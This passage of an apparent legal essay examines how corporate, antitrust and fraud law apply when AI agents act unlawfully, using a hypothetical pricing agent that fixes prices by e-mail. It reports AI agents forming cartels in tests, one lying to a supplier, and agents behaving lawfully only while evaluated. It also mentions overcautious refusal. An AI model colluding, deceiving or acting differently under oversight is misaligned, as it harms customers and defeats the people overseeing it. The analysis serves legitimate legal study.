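Another possibility is LawAI's Fictive Approach, under which an agent's action violates a law if a human taking the same action would have violated it. This works well for a rule such as a ban on selling without a licence. When the rule depends on knowledge, somebody must first decide what the imaginary human knows. If she knows only what the agent represented, an agent that lacked the relevant knowledge is still excused. If she knows what an ordinary shop manager knows, the agent's own state of mind no longer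 matters. LawAI accepts that laws with a mental element may need new doctrines before anyone can apply them to agents.

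## What the company and its directors must know

Delaware's rule applies to directors and officers, and an AI agent is neither. Even if an agent knows that it is breaking the law, a court would still need to find a director or officer who knew. The argument that nobody is in breach assumes that none of them knew, which stops being true once one of them finds out. A court can also treat the company itself as knowing even when no director does.

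### From approval to a vote

Suppose the espresso company's board approves the pricing agent in January and lets it have an e-mail account. By April, profit margins have risen sharply. In June an engineer fixing a fault opens the agent's outbox, finds the messages about the $400 minimum, and tells the head of pricing, who is an officer of the company. In July the head of pricing tells the board, which votes to leave the agent running until the end of the quarter.

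| Month | What people know | The directors' likely position |
|---|---|---|
| January | The agent will set prices and can send e-mail | Protected, or careless if they asked no questions |
| April | Margins are up | At most careless, unless they have other grounds for suspicion |
| June | The engineer and the head of pricing know about the messages | Unchanged, but she must now act or report |
| July | The board knows about the messages and keeps the agent | Conscious disregard, and a knowing violation if they realise that the messages are illegal |

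In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run "a corporate system of espionage". *Caremark* read that holding narrowly in 1996 and required boards to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that tells them whether the company is obeying the law. Travis Laster (2023) of the Delaware Court of Chancery named the two claims that stockholders can bring in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. An information-systems claim alleges that the directors never tried to set up such a system. A red-flags claim alleges that they saw evidence of wrongdoing and consciously ignored it.

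An information-systems claim over the January vote would probably fail. *Stone v. Ritter* requires that the directors "utterly failed" to implement any reporting system, and a company with a legal department and a complaints hotline has one, even if nobody reads the messages the agent sends. The stockholders' best precedent would be *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), in which the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim against directors of an ice cream maker whose board had no process for monitoring food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. The directors of a shop that lets one program set every price might face a similar claim if the board has no way of learning how the program sets them.

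*Caremark* also lets directors and senior officers assume that employees are honest until they have grounds to suspect otherwise. No Delaware court appears to have decided whether they may assume the same of software. Employers have some reason to trust employees, who have reputations to protect and can go to prison. Neither is true of an AI agent, and some models have formed cartels in published tests.

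Peter Kahl argues that directors may delegate operations but not responsibility for the criteria by which the company acts. In January this board chose maximising long-run profit as the criterion. Kahl thinks *Caremark* suits may become the main way questions about governing AI enter corporate law.

A red flag is evidence of misconduct. The April figures alone are not a red flag, because an agent can raise margins lawfully by watching a competitor's prices. But they give a careful director reason to ask how the agent is raising margins.

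June is harder for the head of pricing because of Laster's decision in the McDonald's case. Stockholders had sued David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, for ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. In October 2016, more than a dozen workers had filed complaints with a federal agency, and employees in over thirty cities had walked out. Laster held, for the first time in Delaware, that officers also owe a duty of oversight. Within their own areas, they must try to set up information systems, and they must deal with red flags or report them upward. He thought it unreasonable to infer that Fairhurst did not know about the problem, and let the claim proceed. In March 2023 he dismissed the related claim against the directors, who had responded to the same problem.

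The agent's messages fall clearly within the head of pricing's area. If she says nothing until July, she may have acted in bad faith, even though the directors, who reasonably relied on her, did not. The engineer could not have avoided this problem by telling only the head of marketing. Laster wrote that an officer with credible information about lawbreaking cannot dismiss it as "not in my area".

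Someone whose job is to read an AI agent's logs gets little protection from not having read them. Laster recalls a 2018 case about the drug company Akorn, whose chief executive chaired a quality committee, received its reports and never read them. The court suggested that he might have consciously disregarded the problems.

Officers also face different rules for launching an agent and for monitoring it. Laster concluded that an officer is liable for poor oversight only if she acted in bad faith. He left open the possibility that an officer could be liable without bad faith for an affirmative act that was grossly negligent, which in Delaware company law means roughly reckless. A stockholder suing the head of pricing would therefore rather challenge her decision to launch the agent, if she made it, than her failure to monitor it. The same definition of gross negligence supports the defence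 of the manager who saw a one-in-five chance of a cartel, which is that she disregarded a risk rather than a duty.

By July the directors know of serious misconduct and have chosen to do nothing, so a red-flags claim would be strong. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in 2005, saying that only bad faith could explain the passivity of airline officers who allegedly did nothing when their safety director reported maintenance problems. If the directors also understand that the messages are illegal, their vote is a decision to keep breaking the law, and stockholders could bring what Delaware lawyers call a *Massey* claim. A board that closed the e-mail account that afternoon and then spent three weeks investigating would be in a much stronger position. Switching off an agent takes minutes, so a board has little excuse for letting it run while it investigates.

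### Nine cartels in twelve runs

Suppose the directors' papers in January included a test report showing that the agent had formed cartels in 9 of 12 simulated businesses, as Claude Fable 5 did in Andon Labs' tests. The directors may then have known enough for their approval of the agent to count as knowingly causing a cartel.

Under the Model Penal Code, what counts as knowing about a cartel depends on whether the cartel already exists. A person knows of a future result only if they are "practically certain" of it. For an existing fact, awareness of a "high probability" is enough, unless the person actually believes the fact does not exist. Delaware judges need not follow the Code in a fiduciary case, but it is the most careful statement of this distinction that American lawyers have.

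In January the cartel is a future result, and a 75 per cent chance of it is well short of practical certainty. The estimate is also rough, because twelve runs give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 43 to 95 per cent, and a simulation may be a poor guide to a real shop.

By June, whether the messages exist is a question of present fact, so the "high probability" standard applies. A manager who still thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the agent has formed a cartel might now count as knowing that it has, although she has learned nothing new since January. Courts have not settled on a number for "high probability", but 75 per cent arguably qualifies.

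The January answer becomes more complicated if the company installed the agent in several towns. If there were four, each with the same independent 75 per cent chance of a cartel, the chance of at least one cartel would be 1 − 0.25⁴, or 99.6 per cent. The board would be practically certain that a cartel would form, but would not know where.

Every large business can be almost certain that some of its employees will break the law. McDonald's had over 200,000 employees when its stockholders sued. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of committing a serious crime at work in a given year, about 20 would do so, and the chance that none would is about two in a billion. Nobody thinks that McDonald's directors knowingly cause those crimes by opening restaurants. If such certainty were enough to make directors disloyal, the directors of every large company would be disloyal, however hard they tried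 to prevent crime.

The objection defeats a rule that any predictable violation is a knowing one, but it is a weaker defense of the espresso board. No employer can hire 200,000 people without running some risk of crime, but the espresso board could have withheld the e-mail account or chosen a different model, such as GPT-5.5, which joined no cartel when it competed against Fable 5. The test report also concerned one particular agent, so a closer comparison is a company that hires a sales manager who fixed prices in nine of his last twelve jobs. In *Allis-Chalmers* the court said that a director could be liable if he "recklessly reposed confidence in an obviously untrustworthy employee". Later cases require bad faith, so the hiring alone might no longer be enough to make a director liable.

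The report is therefore better evidence that the directors knew of a danger than that they knew of a violation. If they read it and approved the agent with no safeguards, a stockholder could argue that they consciously disregarded their duty of oversight. That argument would be weak if they had someone review the messages each week and a cartel formed anyway. However, a board can avoid creating this evidence by never ordering a test.

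### Choosing not to look

The law usually treats people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, a doctrine called wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court described two requirements: the defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A head of pricing who strongly suspects a cartel and orders the engineers to stop sending her the agent's logs meets both requirements. She would meet neither if she had never wondered what the agent writes, however careless that was.

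*Global-Tech* requires deliberate action for wilful blindness, and it is unclear whether a manager who suspects something but never opens the file meets that requirement. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) argues that the ease of looking should matter. Someone who could have found a fact with a search lasting milliseconds has a worse excuse than someone who would have needed a team of archivists for months. Perrier thinks this weakens a board's plea of ignorance under *Caremark*, and that skipping a quick search could itself support a finding of wilful blindness.

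He goes further and proposes to measure what a company knows by how quickly and reliably it could find out. For a given way of checking a fact, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + T/\tau^{*}}\,(1-\varepsilon)$$

where T is the expected time the check takes, τ* is a reference time that depends on the context, and ε is the chance that the answer is wrong. The company's score for that fact is the highest that any available method gives. If it passes a threshold suited to the legal standard, the company counts as knowing the fact.

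Suppose the espresso company can have a language model search the agent's e-mail for price agreements. The search goes wrong 3 per cent of the time, the summary 2 per cent and the final check 1 per cent. If these errors are independent, the combined error is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 5.9 per cent. With a search time of one minute and a reference time of one hour, the score is 0.93. If somebody instead had to spend 200 hours reading everything by hand, with a 1 per cent error rate, the score would be about 0.005.

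In this example, the score also depends heavily on the reference time. If a court chose one minute instead of one hour, the score for the quick search would fall from 0.93 to 0.47. A company could also keep its score down by never building the search tool. A high score shows that the company could have found the messages, not that anybody suspected they were there. Delaware courts judge each director's actual state of mind, so the score would be most useful as evidence. For example, a director who admits she was suspicious would find it hard to explain why she did not spend a minute checking.

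### Whose knowledge is the company's

A company has no mind of its own, so courts normally look to the state of mind of someone who acted for it. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an essay on corporate crime, describes the basic American doctrine, which dates back to a 1909 Supreme Court case about a railway. Under this doctrine, called *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), a prosecutor can attribute to a company the guilty state of mind of an officer, employee or other legal agent who was acting within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If the head of pricing had sent the messages herself, the law would treat the company as having intended to fix prices, regardless of what the directors knew.

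Under general agency law, a company is also treated as knowing what an employee learns if it matters to that employee's job. The espresso company may therefore have known about the messages in June, a month before its board did. But the doctrine does not attribute employees' knowledge to the directors, so a court could fine the company for a knowing violation and still find that no director had acted in bad faith.

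Some courts have added together what different employees know. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge, so that if one knew part of the reporting rule and another knew a different part, the bank knew both.

Critics object that pooling employees' knowledge can give a company a guilty mind when every employee is innocent. A cashier who sees the money and a clerk who knows the rule may each have done nothing wrong. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let pooled knowledge prove that a government contractor had knowingly submitted false claims. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* defends a narrower use of pooling, drawing on management cybernetics, the study of how organisations regulate themselves.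 It proposes that a judge should let a jury pool employees' knowledge when the company has allowed its internal controls to become too weak for the complexity the law requires them to handle. This would cover a company whose pricing staff and lawyers never speak to each other.

Pooling what employees know adds surprisingly little to the company's knowledge when an agent does the work. In the example of the trading agent that bought a takeover target's shares, the head of purchasing knew about the offer and the treasurer knew that the agent was trading, but no employee knew about the purchase itself. In the espresso cartel example, no employee knew about the cartel before June.

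Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, has tried for several years to fill that gap. Writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), he pointed out that *respondeat superior* defines a company's state of mind by its employees' states of mind, so the inquiry stops when an algorithm made the decision. Looking for a guilty programmer does not solve this, because a self-learning algorithm can cause harm even if everyone involved is innocent. He also warned that companies would automate too early to escape liability.

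Diamantis proposed that if a company uses an algorithm in an employee's role, a court should treat the company as having the state of mind it would have had if employees had behaved the same way. *The Extended Corporate Mind* defends this with the philosophical thesis that a person's mind can include outside aids such as a calculator or a card index. A company's mind could likewise include the algorithms that help it think. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021) gives a more practical reason. The law holds companies responsible for their employees because companies control them and benefit from their work, and both are true of algorithms. *Employed Algorithms* (2022) turns these conditions into a test. Under it, a company employs an algorithm if it has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it, and is then liable as though the algorithm were a human employee.

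Parity gives sensible results for the espresso shops. Employees who e-mailed a competitor to fix a minimum price would have intended to fix it, so a company whose agent does the same intended it too. Employees who only watched the competitor's prices would have made no agreement, so neither has a company whose learning agent only watches them. The test for employment is harder to apply when an outside vendor trains and runs the agent, because the shop takes the profit while the vendor has much of the control.

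Parity also shares a difficulty with LawAI's Fictive Approach, since somebody must decide what the imaginary human knows. For example, an employee who received a confidential e-mail among thousands of others might have read it carefully or skimmed past it. *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) sets out what a good model of vicarious liability for AI should achieve and finds that most existing models fail.

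Even perfect parity between AI agents and employees would leave directors with the same liability they have under *Stone v. Ritter* when an employee commits a crime. They would be liable only for what they themselves knew or chose to disregard, while the company would be liable for the agent's cartel.

### The programmer's state of mind

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what a company knew when its software acted alone. The case involved two companies that traded on a cryptocurrency exchange without any human approving the trades. Quoine ran the exchange and also made most of the offers on it. B2C2 traded using software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone.

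Boonen's software calculated its offers from existing ones. In case the exchange ran out of offers, he gave the software a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one ether, another cryptocurrency. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its own trading program, which stopped making offers. As the remaining offers ran out, the exchange's software wrongly classified some customers as unable to repay the ether they had borrowed, and began buying ether for them at the best price available. That was Boonen's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled all 13 resulting trades, and B2C2 sued.

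Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. Nobody at B2C2 had been aware of the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge to examine. Both programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. The court therefore traced the output back to the programmer, Boonen, and considered what he knew from the time he wrote the software until the trades took place. If he had learned of the mistake during that time and let the software run in order to profit, that knowledge would have counted.

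Knowing the type of mistake would have been enough, even if Boonen had not foreseen these particular trades, if he had realised that his offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake" and had set out to exploit that. But the majority found that he had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

This case is a useful precedent on frequency from outside criminal law. The court accepted knowledge of a type of event instead of knowledge of the specific event, but it still looked for something close to certainty. A developer who knows that an agent forms cartels in most test runs knows about this type of event, but does not know that every launch will produce a cartel.

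The court's reasoning is hard to apply to learning agents because it described deterministic programs in two ways that don't both fit them. It said that such a program always gives the same output for the same input, and that it cannot develop its own responses. A Q-learning program that has finished training fits the first description, since its table no longer changes, but not the second, since it developed its responses itself. Tracing a price of $385 back through the program leads to a builder who never chose it and may have no idea why the program charges it on a given day, even if they can explain how the program learned.

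With a language-model agent, the search leads to too many people: the AI company that trained the model, the engineer who connected it to e-mail and the head of pricing who wrote its instructions. Perhaps none of them expected the messages. The court's focus on the person running the algorithm is the part of its approach that still applies best, because that person can learn what the program is doing and stop it.

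Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought if he had known the circumstances. Boonen himself e-mailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". A reasonable head of pricing at the espresso shop who read the messages would surely have recognised price fixing at once, so this test would remove the advantage of leaving software unsupervised. But Mance wanted to reverse trades that had produced an undeserved windfall. It would be much harsher to call a director disloyal because of something she would have recognised if she had seen it.

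### "The model did it"

American officials have begun to say that companies may not blame their software. On 14 May 2026, Daniel Glad, the head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, gave a speech on algorithms and language models (Mayer Brown, *Collusion by Code*, 2026). In the speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, he told companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance" but "the beginning of the next question". He said that a company whose only control is to follow the model has no meaningful controls.

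Those remarks concern the quality of a company's precautions. Glad took a more traditional view of guilt itself. He located intent in a person's choice to contribute to a system and rely on it, and said that it depends on what the person knew and did with that knowledge. He added that he was not previewing a theory for bringing charges. On his account, a manager who uses an agent to arrange a cartel is as guilty as one who phones the competitor. He did not explain how prosecutors would treat a manager who did not know that the agent was arranging one.

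His account is much less favourable to the directors in July. Because ignorance of the Sherman Act is no excuse, a lawyer's approval is no defence to a criminal charge under it. In a Delaware stockholder suit, by contrast, mistaken legal advice helped to protect TransUnion's directors from a finding of bad faith.

The directors also have less time to report than they may think. In January 2026 the Justice Department paid its first antitrust whistleblower reward, $1 million. Glad expects engineers and data scientists to be likely informants, because far more people can see an algorithm working than could hear a traditional cartel's conversations. The engineer who found the messages may call the department while the board is still waiting for the end of the quarter. The company could then lose its chance of leniency, which is reserved for the first company to report.

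California has written a similar principle into its civil law. When a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The statute is narrower than it sounds. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which analyzed an earlier version of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the argument it bars. Its example of a failed attempt was Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity but still had to pay a misinformed passenger about $812. The committee stressed that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. Business groups feared that the bill would keep out evidence about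 causation and foreseeability, but the final text expressly lets defendants present it.

In California, the espresso company cannot answer a customer's suit by saying that the agent acted by itself. This helps the customer little if the claim requires knowledge, because the company can still say that nobody knew. The company would then be denying that the customer has proved the claim, not blaming the agent. A director sued by stockholders would make the same denial.

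The statute helps more where the plaintiff only has to show that the defendant should have foreseen the harm. California made this kind of claim when it sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that an attack by the company's agents on another firm's systems was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Under such a standard, a test report showing 9 cartels in 12 runs would be strong evidence, even if everyone at the company hoped the agents would not form cartels again.

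## Rules that do not ask about knowledge, and agents built to obey the law

The fourth premise of the argument that nobody is in breach is that bad faith requires knowledge. This is roughly right under Delaware law. But lawmakers can govern the same conduct with rules that apply regardless of what anyone knew, and some such rules already exist. They could also require companies to use agents that refuse to break the law.

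Ayres and Balkin make the most general case for dropping the knowledge requirement. They think AI agents lack intentions in the human sense.

1. If liability depends on intention and programs have none, using a program may free a company from liability.
2. The law already copes with people whose thoughts nobody can see, and with companies, which have no single mind. It either treats them as having intended what they did or holds them to a standard of conduct that ignores what they thought.
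3. Where the law insists on a person's actual state of mind, the best reason is to protect human freedom.
4. Programs have no freedom to protect.

Therefore the law should hold the people and companies behind programs to objective standards.

Their example of protecting freedom is *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats. The Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the speaker had some understanding of how threatening his words were. Otherwise, Justice Elena Kagan reasoned, people unsure which speech is illegal would censor themselves. This concern doesn't apply to programs, because they don't censor themselves out of fear.

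The argument is weakest where it moves from the program to the company. The company, rather than the program, pays any damages, and it may switch off a useful agent if it is unsure what the law allows. Ayres and Balkin can hardly dismiss this objection, since they insist that human beings are always the real parties. Their best reply is probably that a shop setting prices has a weaker claim to protection than a citizen speaking in public. They also avoid the problem with a simpler argument, that nobody should be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

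### Care, presumed intention and strict liability

Ayres and Balkin work out their proposal only for defamation and copyright, but it carries over to pricing and trading. Under a standard of reasonable care, a court would ask whether a sensible shop would have given its pricing agent an e-mail account without reading the messages it sent. In the trading case, the court would ask whether a sensible company would have let its share-buying agent read the purchasing department's mail. It could answer both questions without deciding what anyone knew.

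A reasonable-care standard can be lenient, though. A company is liable if its head of pricing fixes prices by e-mail, however carefully it trained her. But if an AI agent sends the same e-mails and the company owes only reasonable care, a careful company pays its customers nothing. Replacing her with software would then reduce the company's liability, which Ayres and Balkin wanted to prevent.

They also propose presuming that programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, which avoids this result. A cartel is the foreseeable consequence of proposing a $400 minimum to a competitor, so the law would treat the agent as having intended one. The presumption helps less with insider trading, because that offence depends on what the buyer was aware of when buying shares, and presuming that the buyer intended to own them does not establish that awareness.

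Strict liability would cover both cases, because the company would be liable for what its agent did regardless of care or intention. In December 2023 Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced a bill that came close to this for securities law. According to Ayres and Balkin, it would have removed the scienter requirement and made companies strictly liable for violations unless they "took reasonable steps" to prevent them. The bill lapsed with that Congress. Under a rule like the bill's, the espresso company would have to show that it had kept its trading agent away from confidential e-mail, and nobody would have to prove what the treasurer knew.

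| Rule | Agent fixes $400 by message | Agent buys shares after reading a confidential e-mail | Two agents reach $385 by watching each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Liable if precautions were poor | Liable if precautions were poor | No violation |
| Presumed intention | Liable | Unclear | No violation |
| Strict liability | Liable | Liable | No violation |

None of these rules reaches the last column, where the missing element is an agreement and not a state of mind.

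Strict liability could deter too much. American antitrust plaintiffs recover three times their losses, partly because many cartels escape detection. If a cartel costs customers $1 million and has a one-in-three chance of being caught, triple damages make the expected payment $1 million, which equals the harm. An agent that keeps complete logs might raise the chance of detection to 90 per cent and the expected payment to $2.7 million. Some companies would then give up agents that do more good than harm. This supports lowering the multiple for violations that nobody at the company knew about, but it is a weak reason to remove liability for them entirely.

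The standard of care also needs a benchmark. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describe a proposal by Diamantis that an AI system behaves unreasonably if it causes injury more often than the average for all humans and AI systems doing the same kind of work. Suppose 1 per cent of human managers and 10 per cent of agents fix prices. If agents set half of all prices, the combined rate is 5.5 per cent and the agents clearly fail the test. If they set 95 per cent, the combined rate is 9.55 per cent and they barely fail. Once agents set all prices, the average agent can't fail, so a regulator would need to establish the human rate in advance.

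The other serious objection is that objective standards erase the moral distinction between disloyalty and carelessness. A finding of bad faith marks a director as disloyal, which is much worse than being careless. Applying a reasonable-person test to directors would revive Eisenberg's reading of good faith, which Delaware's courts have not followed. Ayres and Balkin would go further and require the highest standard of care from a company whose programs do a fiduciary's work.

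The two ideas can coexist if they govern different relationships. Customers who overpaid because of a cartel lose the same amount whatever the directors knew, so an objective standard suits the company's liability to them. Knowledge can remain the test of whether a director was disloyal to stockholders. The drawback is that stockholders bear most of the penalty when directors are careless, as they generally do now.

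### Duties to have procedures

American securities law already punishes some firms for poor precautions alone. Since 1988 stockbrokers and investment advisers have had to maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of inside information. The SEC can act on bad policies without proving that anybody traded illegally. In 2020 Ares Management, an investment firm, paid $1 million in such a case. An adviser that connected a trading agent to the whole firm's e-mail could break the rule before the agent bought any shares. The espresso company is neither a broker nor an adviser, so it has no such duty when it invests its own spare cash.

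Britain applies a similar idea to fraud. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organisation commits an offence if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation. Prosecutors do not have to show that any director knew about the fraud. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none. The offence took effect on 1 September 2025.

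The UK offence of failing to prevent fraud probably does not cover an act with no dishonest human behind it. Suppose a large British retailer's agent falsely tells a supplier that it has a lower quote from another distributor, as Claude Fable 5 did in a simulation. A human buyer who told the same lie to get a discount might well commit fraud. But the retailer is liable only if an associated person committed the underlying fraud, and software is not a person. Fraud also requires dishonesty, and to decide whether a defendant was dishonest, English courts first ask what the defendant actually knew or believed. If nobody at the retailer knew about the lie, there seems to be no fraud that the retailer failed to prevent.

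The result would change if the retailer had hired a software firm whose staff deliberately built the agent to lie, because those staff could commit the fraud themselves. The Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements that someone submits to a machine, but Parliament apparently did not consider that a machine might make them. Price fixing and insider dealing are not on the list of underlying offences.

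Parliament could extend the offence to conduct that would be fraud if a person had done it. A court would then have to decide what that imaginary person believed.

### Judging a pricing program by what it does

The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that competition law should ban certain pricing algorithms. He reasoned that the law relies on evidence of communication between human managers because nobody can observe their pricing strategies directly. But an authority can read an algorithm's code, or feed the algorithm invented price histories and record its responses. Under Harrington's proposal, a firm would break the law by using an algorithm with forbidden properties, even if it had no agreement with a competitor.

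To decide what to forbid, researchers would train many programs in simulated markets and look for properties that appear when prices end up high but not when they end up competitive. They would then prevent the programs from learning those properties and check whether prices fell. This procedure matters because a crude ban, such as one on cutting a price in response to a competitor's cut, could block ordinary competition as well as punishment.

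The obvious thing to ban is a reward-punishment strategy. Tran and Yu designed their forced price cuts to detect such punishment directly, without relying on high prices or on what agents write. But agents that keep prices high by not changing them, as Lee's Gemini and Claude agents mostly did, might pass this test while their customers kept overpaying.

Jason Hartline and co-authors proposed a different test in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024). It measures regret, which in this literature is not an emotion but the extra profit a seller could have made by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed as they were. *Best-in-hindsight regret* compares the seller's actual profit with what it would have earned from the best single price, charged every day. *Calibrated regret*, also known as swap regret, takes each price the seller used and finds the best replacement for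 it on the days it was used:

$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p}\max_{p'}\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}\big[\pi(p',r_t)-\pi(p,r_t)\big]$$

Here T is the number of days, p_t is the seller's price on day t, r_t is the rival's price that day, and π is the seller's profit.

Suppose two shops sell the same espresso machine, which costs them $200. Ten customers come each day and buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. The shops can charge $250, $300, $350 or $400, and over four days both charge each price in turn, in that order.

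| Both shops charge | Actual profit per shop | Best replacement price | Profit at that price | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $1,000 | $350 | $1,500 | $500 |
| $350 | $750 | $300 | $1,000 | $250 |
| $300 | $500 | None better | $500 | $0 |
| $250 | $250 | None better | $250 | $0 |

Each shop earned $2,500. The best single price, $300, would also have earned $2,500, so best-in-hindsight regret is zero. Calibrated regret is $750 over the four days, or $187.50 a day, because both shops passed up profitable price cuts when prices were high. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives a further reason to prefer calibrated regret, the stricter measure. If a program keeps only its best-in-hindsight regret low, an opponent can manipulate it into charging prices above the competitive level.

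In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, a shop that charges $385 when its rival does too has high regret, because cutting its price to $332 would raise that day's profit by 22 per cent. If both charge the competitive price of $295, it has no regret. A shop without competitors also passes the test at its monopoly price, because no other price would earn it more. The test therefore distinguishes a lawful monopolist from two shops that have stopped competing, which a simple price cap would not do.

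Regret is calculated with the rival's prices held fixed, so the test requires a shop to set its price as though its competitor would never react. Turner thought a court couldn't order that without deciding what an espresso machine should cost. An audit avoids this problem because the auditor only measures how much profit the shop passed up. But existing American law doesn't require low regret, so a legislature would have to make it a legal duty.

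The auditor also has to estimate what the shop would have sold at prices it rarely charged. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* therefore seeks an audit that any low-regret program can pass once its owner adds a routine for collecting the necessary data, with only a small loss of profit and a little extra time. A program whose plausible regret is at least twice the permitted level should fail with high probability. The 2025 version uses *pessimistic* regret, the highest figure compatible with the data, so greater uncertainty makes the seller more likely to fail.

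A bigger difficulty is that the auditor must know the seller's costs. If the espresso shop claimed that each machine cost it $306 instead of $200, its price of $385 would look competitive. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that programs can pass the audit by pretending to have higher costs. The audit can also fail when no one lies. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulation in which Q-learning programs settled on prices that would have been competitive for sellers with higher costs, and the audit missed them. Invoices would largely solve this problem for an espresso shop, but a hotel's cost for one more night in a room is harder to determine.

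High regret doesn't prove collusion either. Lee's GPT agents, which priced themselves out of the market, would fail an audit simply because they set prices badly. A regulator concerned with overcharging might accept that result, but a court deciding whether to punish somebody should not.

### Agents that refuse

All these rules assume that an agent may break the law and that someone will look for warning signs or deal with the violation afterwards. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers instead build agents that refuse to break the law. A law-following AI serves its principal, the person or company it works for, but only within the law. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but breaks the law when that would benefit its principal and the risk seems worth taking.

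An espresso agent told only to maximise long-run profit is close to a henchman. It might still avoid many crimes because fines reduce profit, but it would avoid the crimes that are easy to detect more than the ones that do the most harm. Andon Labs suspected Fable 5 of behaving this way.

The proposal extends an old principle of agency law. A human agent has no duty to carry out an unlawful instruction and remains personally liable if she does. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that agency law developed on the assumption that every agent has legal duties of its own. If AI agents have none, a company can give work to an agent that is not itself legally forbidden from doing wrong.

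Older proposals for law-abiding machines usually translated particular rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think that is no longer necessary, because language models can read statutes and judgments, and an agent could consult a lawyer in hard cases. They care most about the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law. They don't demand perfect obedience to every regulation, and they accept that an agent might sometimes take an action that could turn out to be illegal. In high-stakes settings, a deployer might have to show that its agent follows the law before using it. Their case is strongest for agents used by governments, because officials often have immunity from lawsuits. They are unsure when private companies should face the same requirement.

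A law-following agent at the espresso shop would refuse to send the message proposing $400. It could still lawfully watch the competitor and hold its price at $385. It would prevent the crime but might not save customers much money.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes a dilemma for agents built to obey the law. An agent that follows the letter of the law may find the nearest strategy that the wording doesn't forbid, while one that follows its spirit has to judge what the law is for, which returns its developers to the problem of teaching it values. The dilemma is less severe in antitrust than it sounds, because American courts have deliberately left this kind of pricing lawful. An agent that declined to match a competitor's public price would be applying a stricter rule than the courts do.

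Her more damaging criticism concerns "performative compliance", in which an agent may learn to obey the law when it is being evaluated and break it when oversight weakens. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that agents will not follow the law by default, but Hernandez Delgado finds no technical reason in their article to think that obedience to the law is easier to instil than good values. Claude Opus 4.8 illustrates her worry, since Andon Labs attributed its refusals to join cartels to fear of consequences. She recommends testing whether agents' conduct changes with context and monitoring them after deployment.

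More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. Lawfare reports that one concern was perfect enforcement. People often resent strict automatic enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and legislators may have written some rules expecting officials to enforce them rarely. Developers would also have to choose whether an agent interprets a statute by its wording or by its purpose, and the agent would then apply that choice on an enormous scale. Another risk is that agents would refuse too much. For example, a pricing agent that would not look at a competitor's website because of antitrust law would be useless and would protect nobody.

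Participants also disagreed about whether to rely on liability instead. Some thought that rules adapted from employer liability would give private companies enough reason to obey the law. Others doubted it because insurers will often pay the damages, and insurance seems to have done little to improve companies' cybersecurity. Few disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials, so the case for designing agents to refuse illegal actions is stronger for a police department than for the espresso shop.

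### As if a human had done it

To build an agent that obeys the law, someone must be able to tell when it has broken the law. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, notes that this is difficult because the law imposes duties on persons. AI agents, like animals, are not currently legal persons, so they have no legal duties to break.

The Fictive Approach avoids this problem by asking whether a human would have broken the law by doing the same thing. It needs no new legal category and matches the way people already talk. O'Keefe prefers the Actual Approach, under which the law would make agents "legal actors" that have duties but need not have rights. An agent could then itself violate the Sherman Act. O'Keefe and colleagues compare such an agent to a knife that could detect that it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade. It would be reasonable to require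 such a knife to do so.

The Fictive Approach is hard to apply when legality depends on knowledge, as it does for the trading agent that bought shares on Friday after reading that a tender offer would follow on Monday. Buying shares is normally legal, so whether the imaginary human broke the law depends on what that person had read and remembered.

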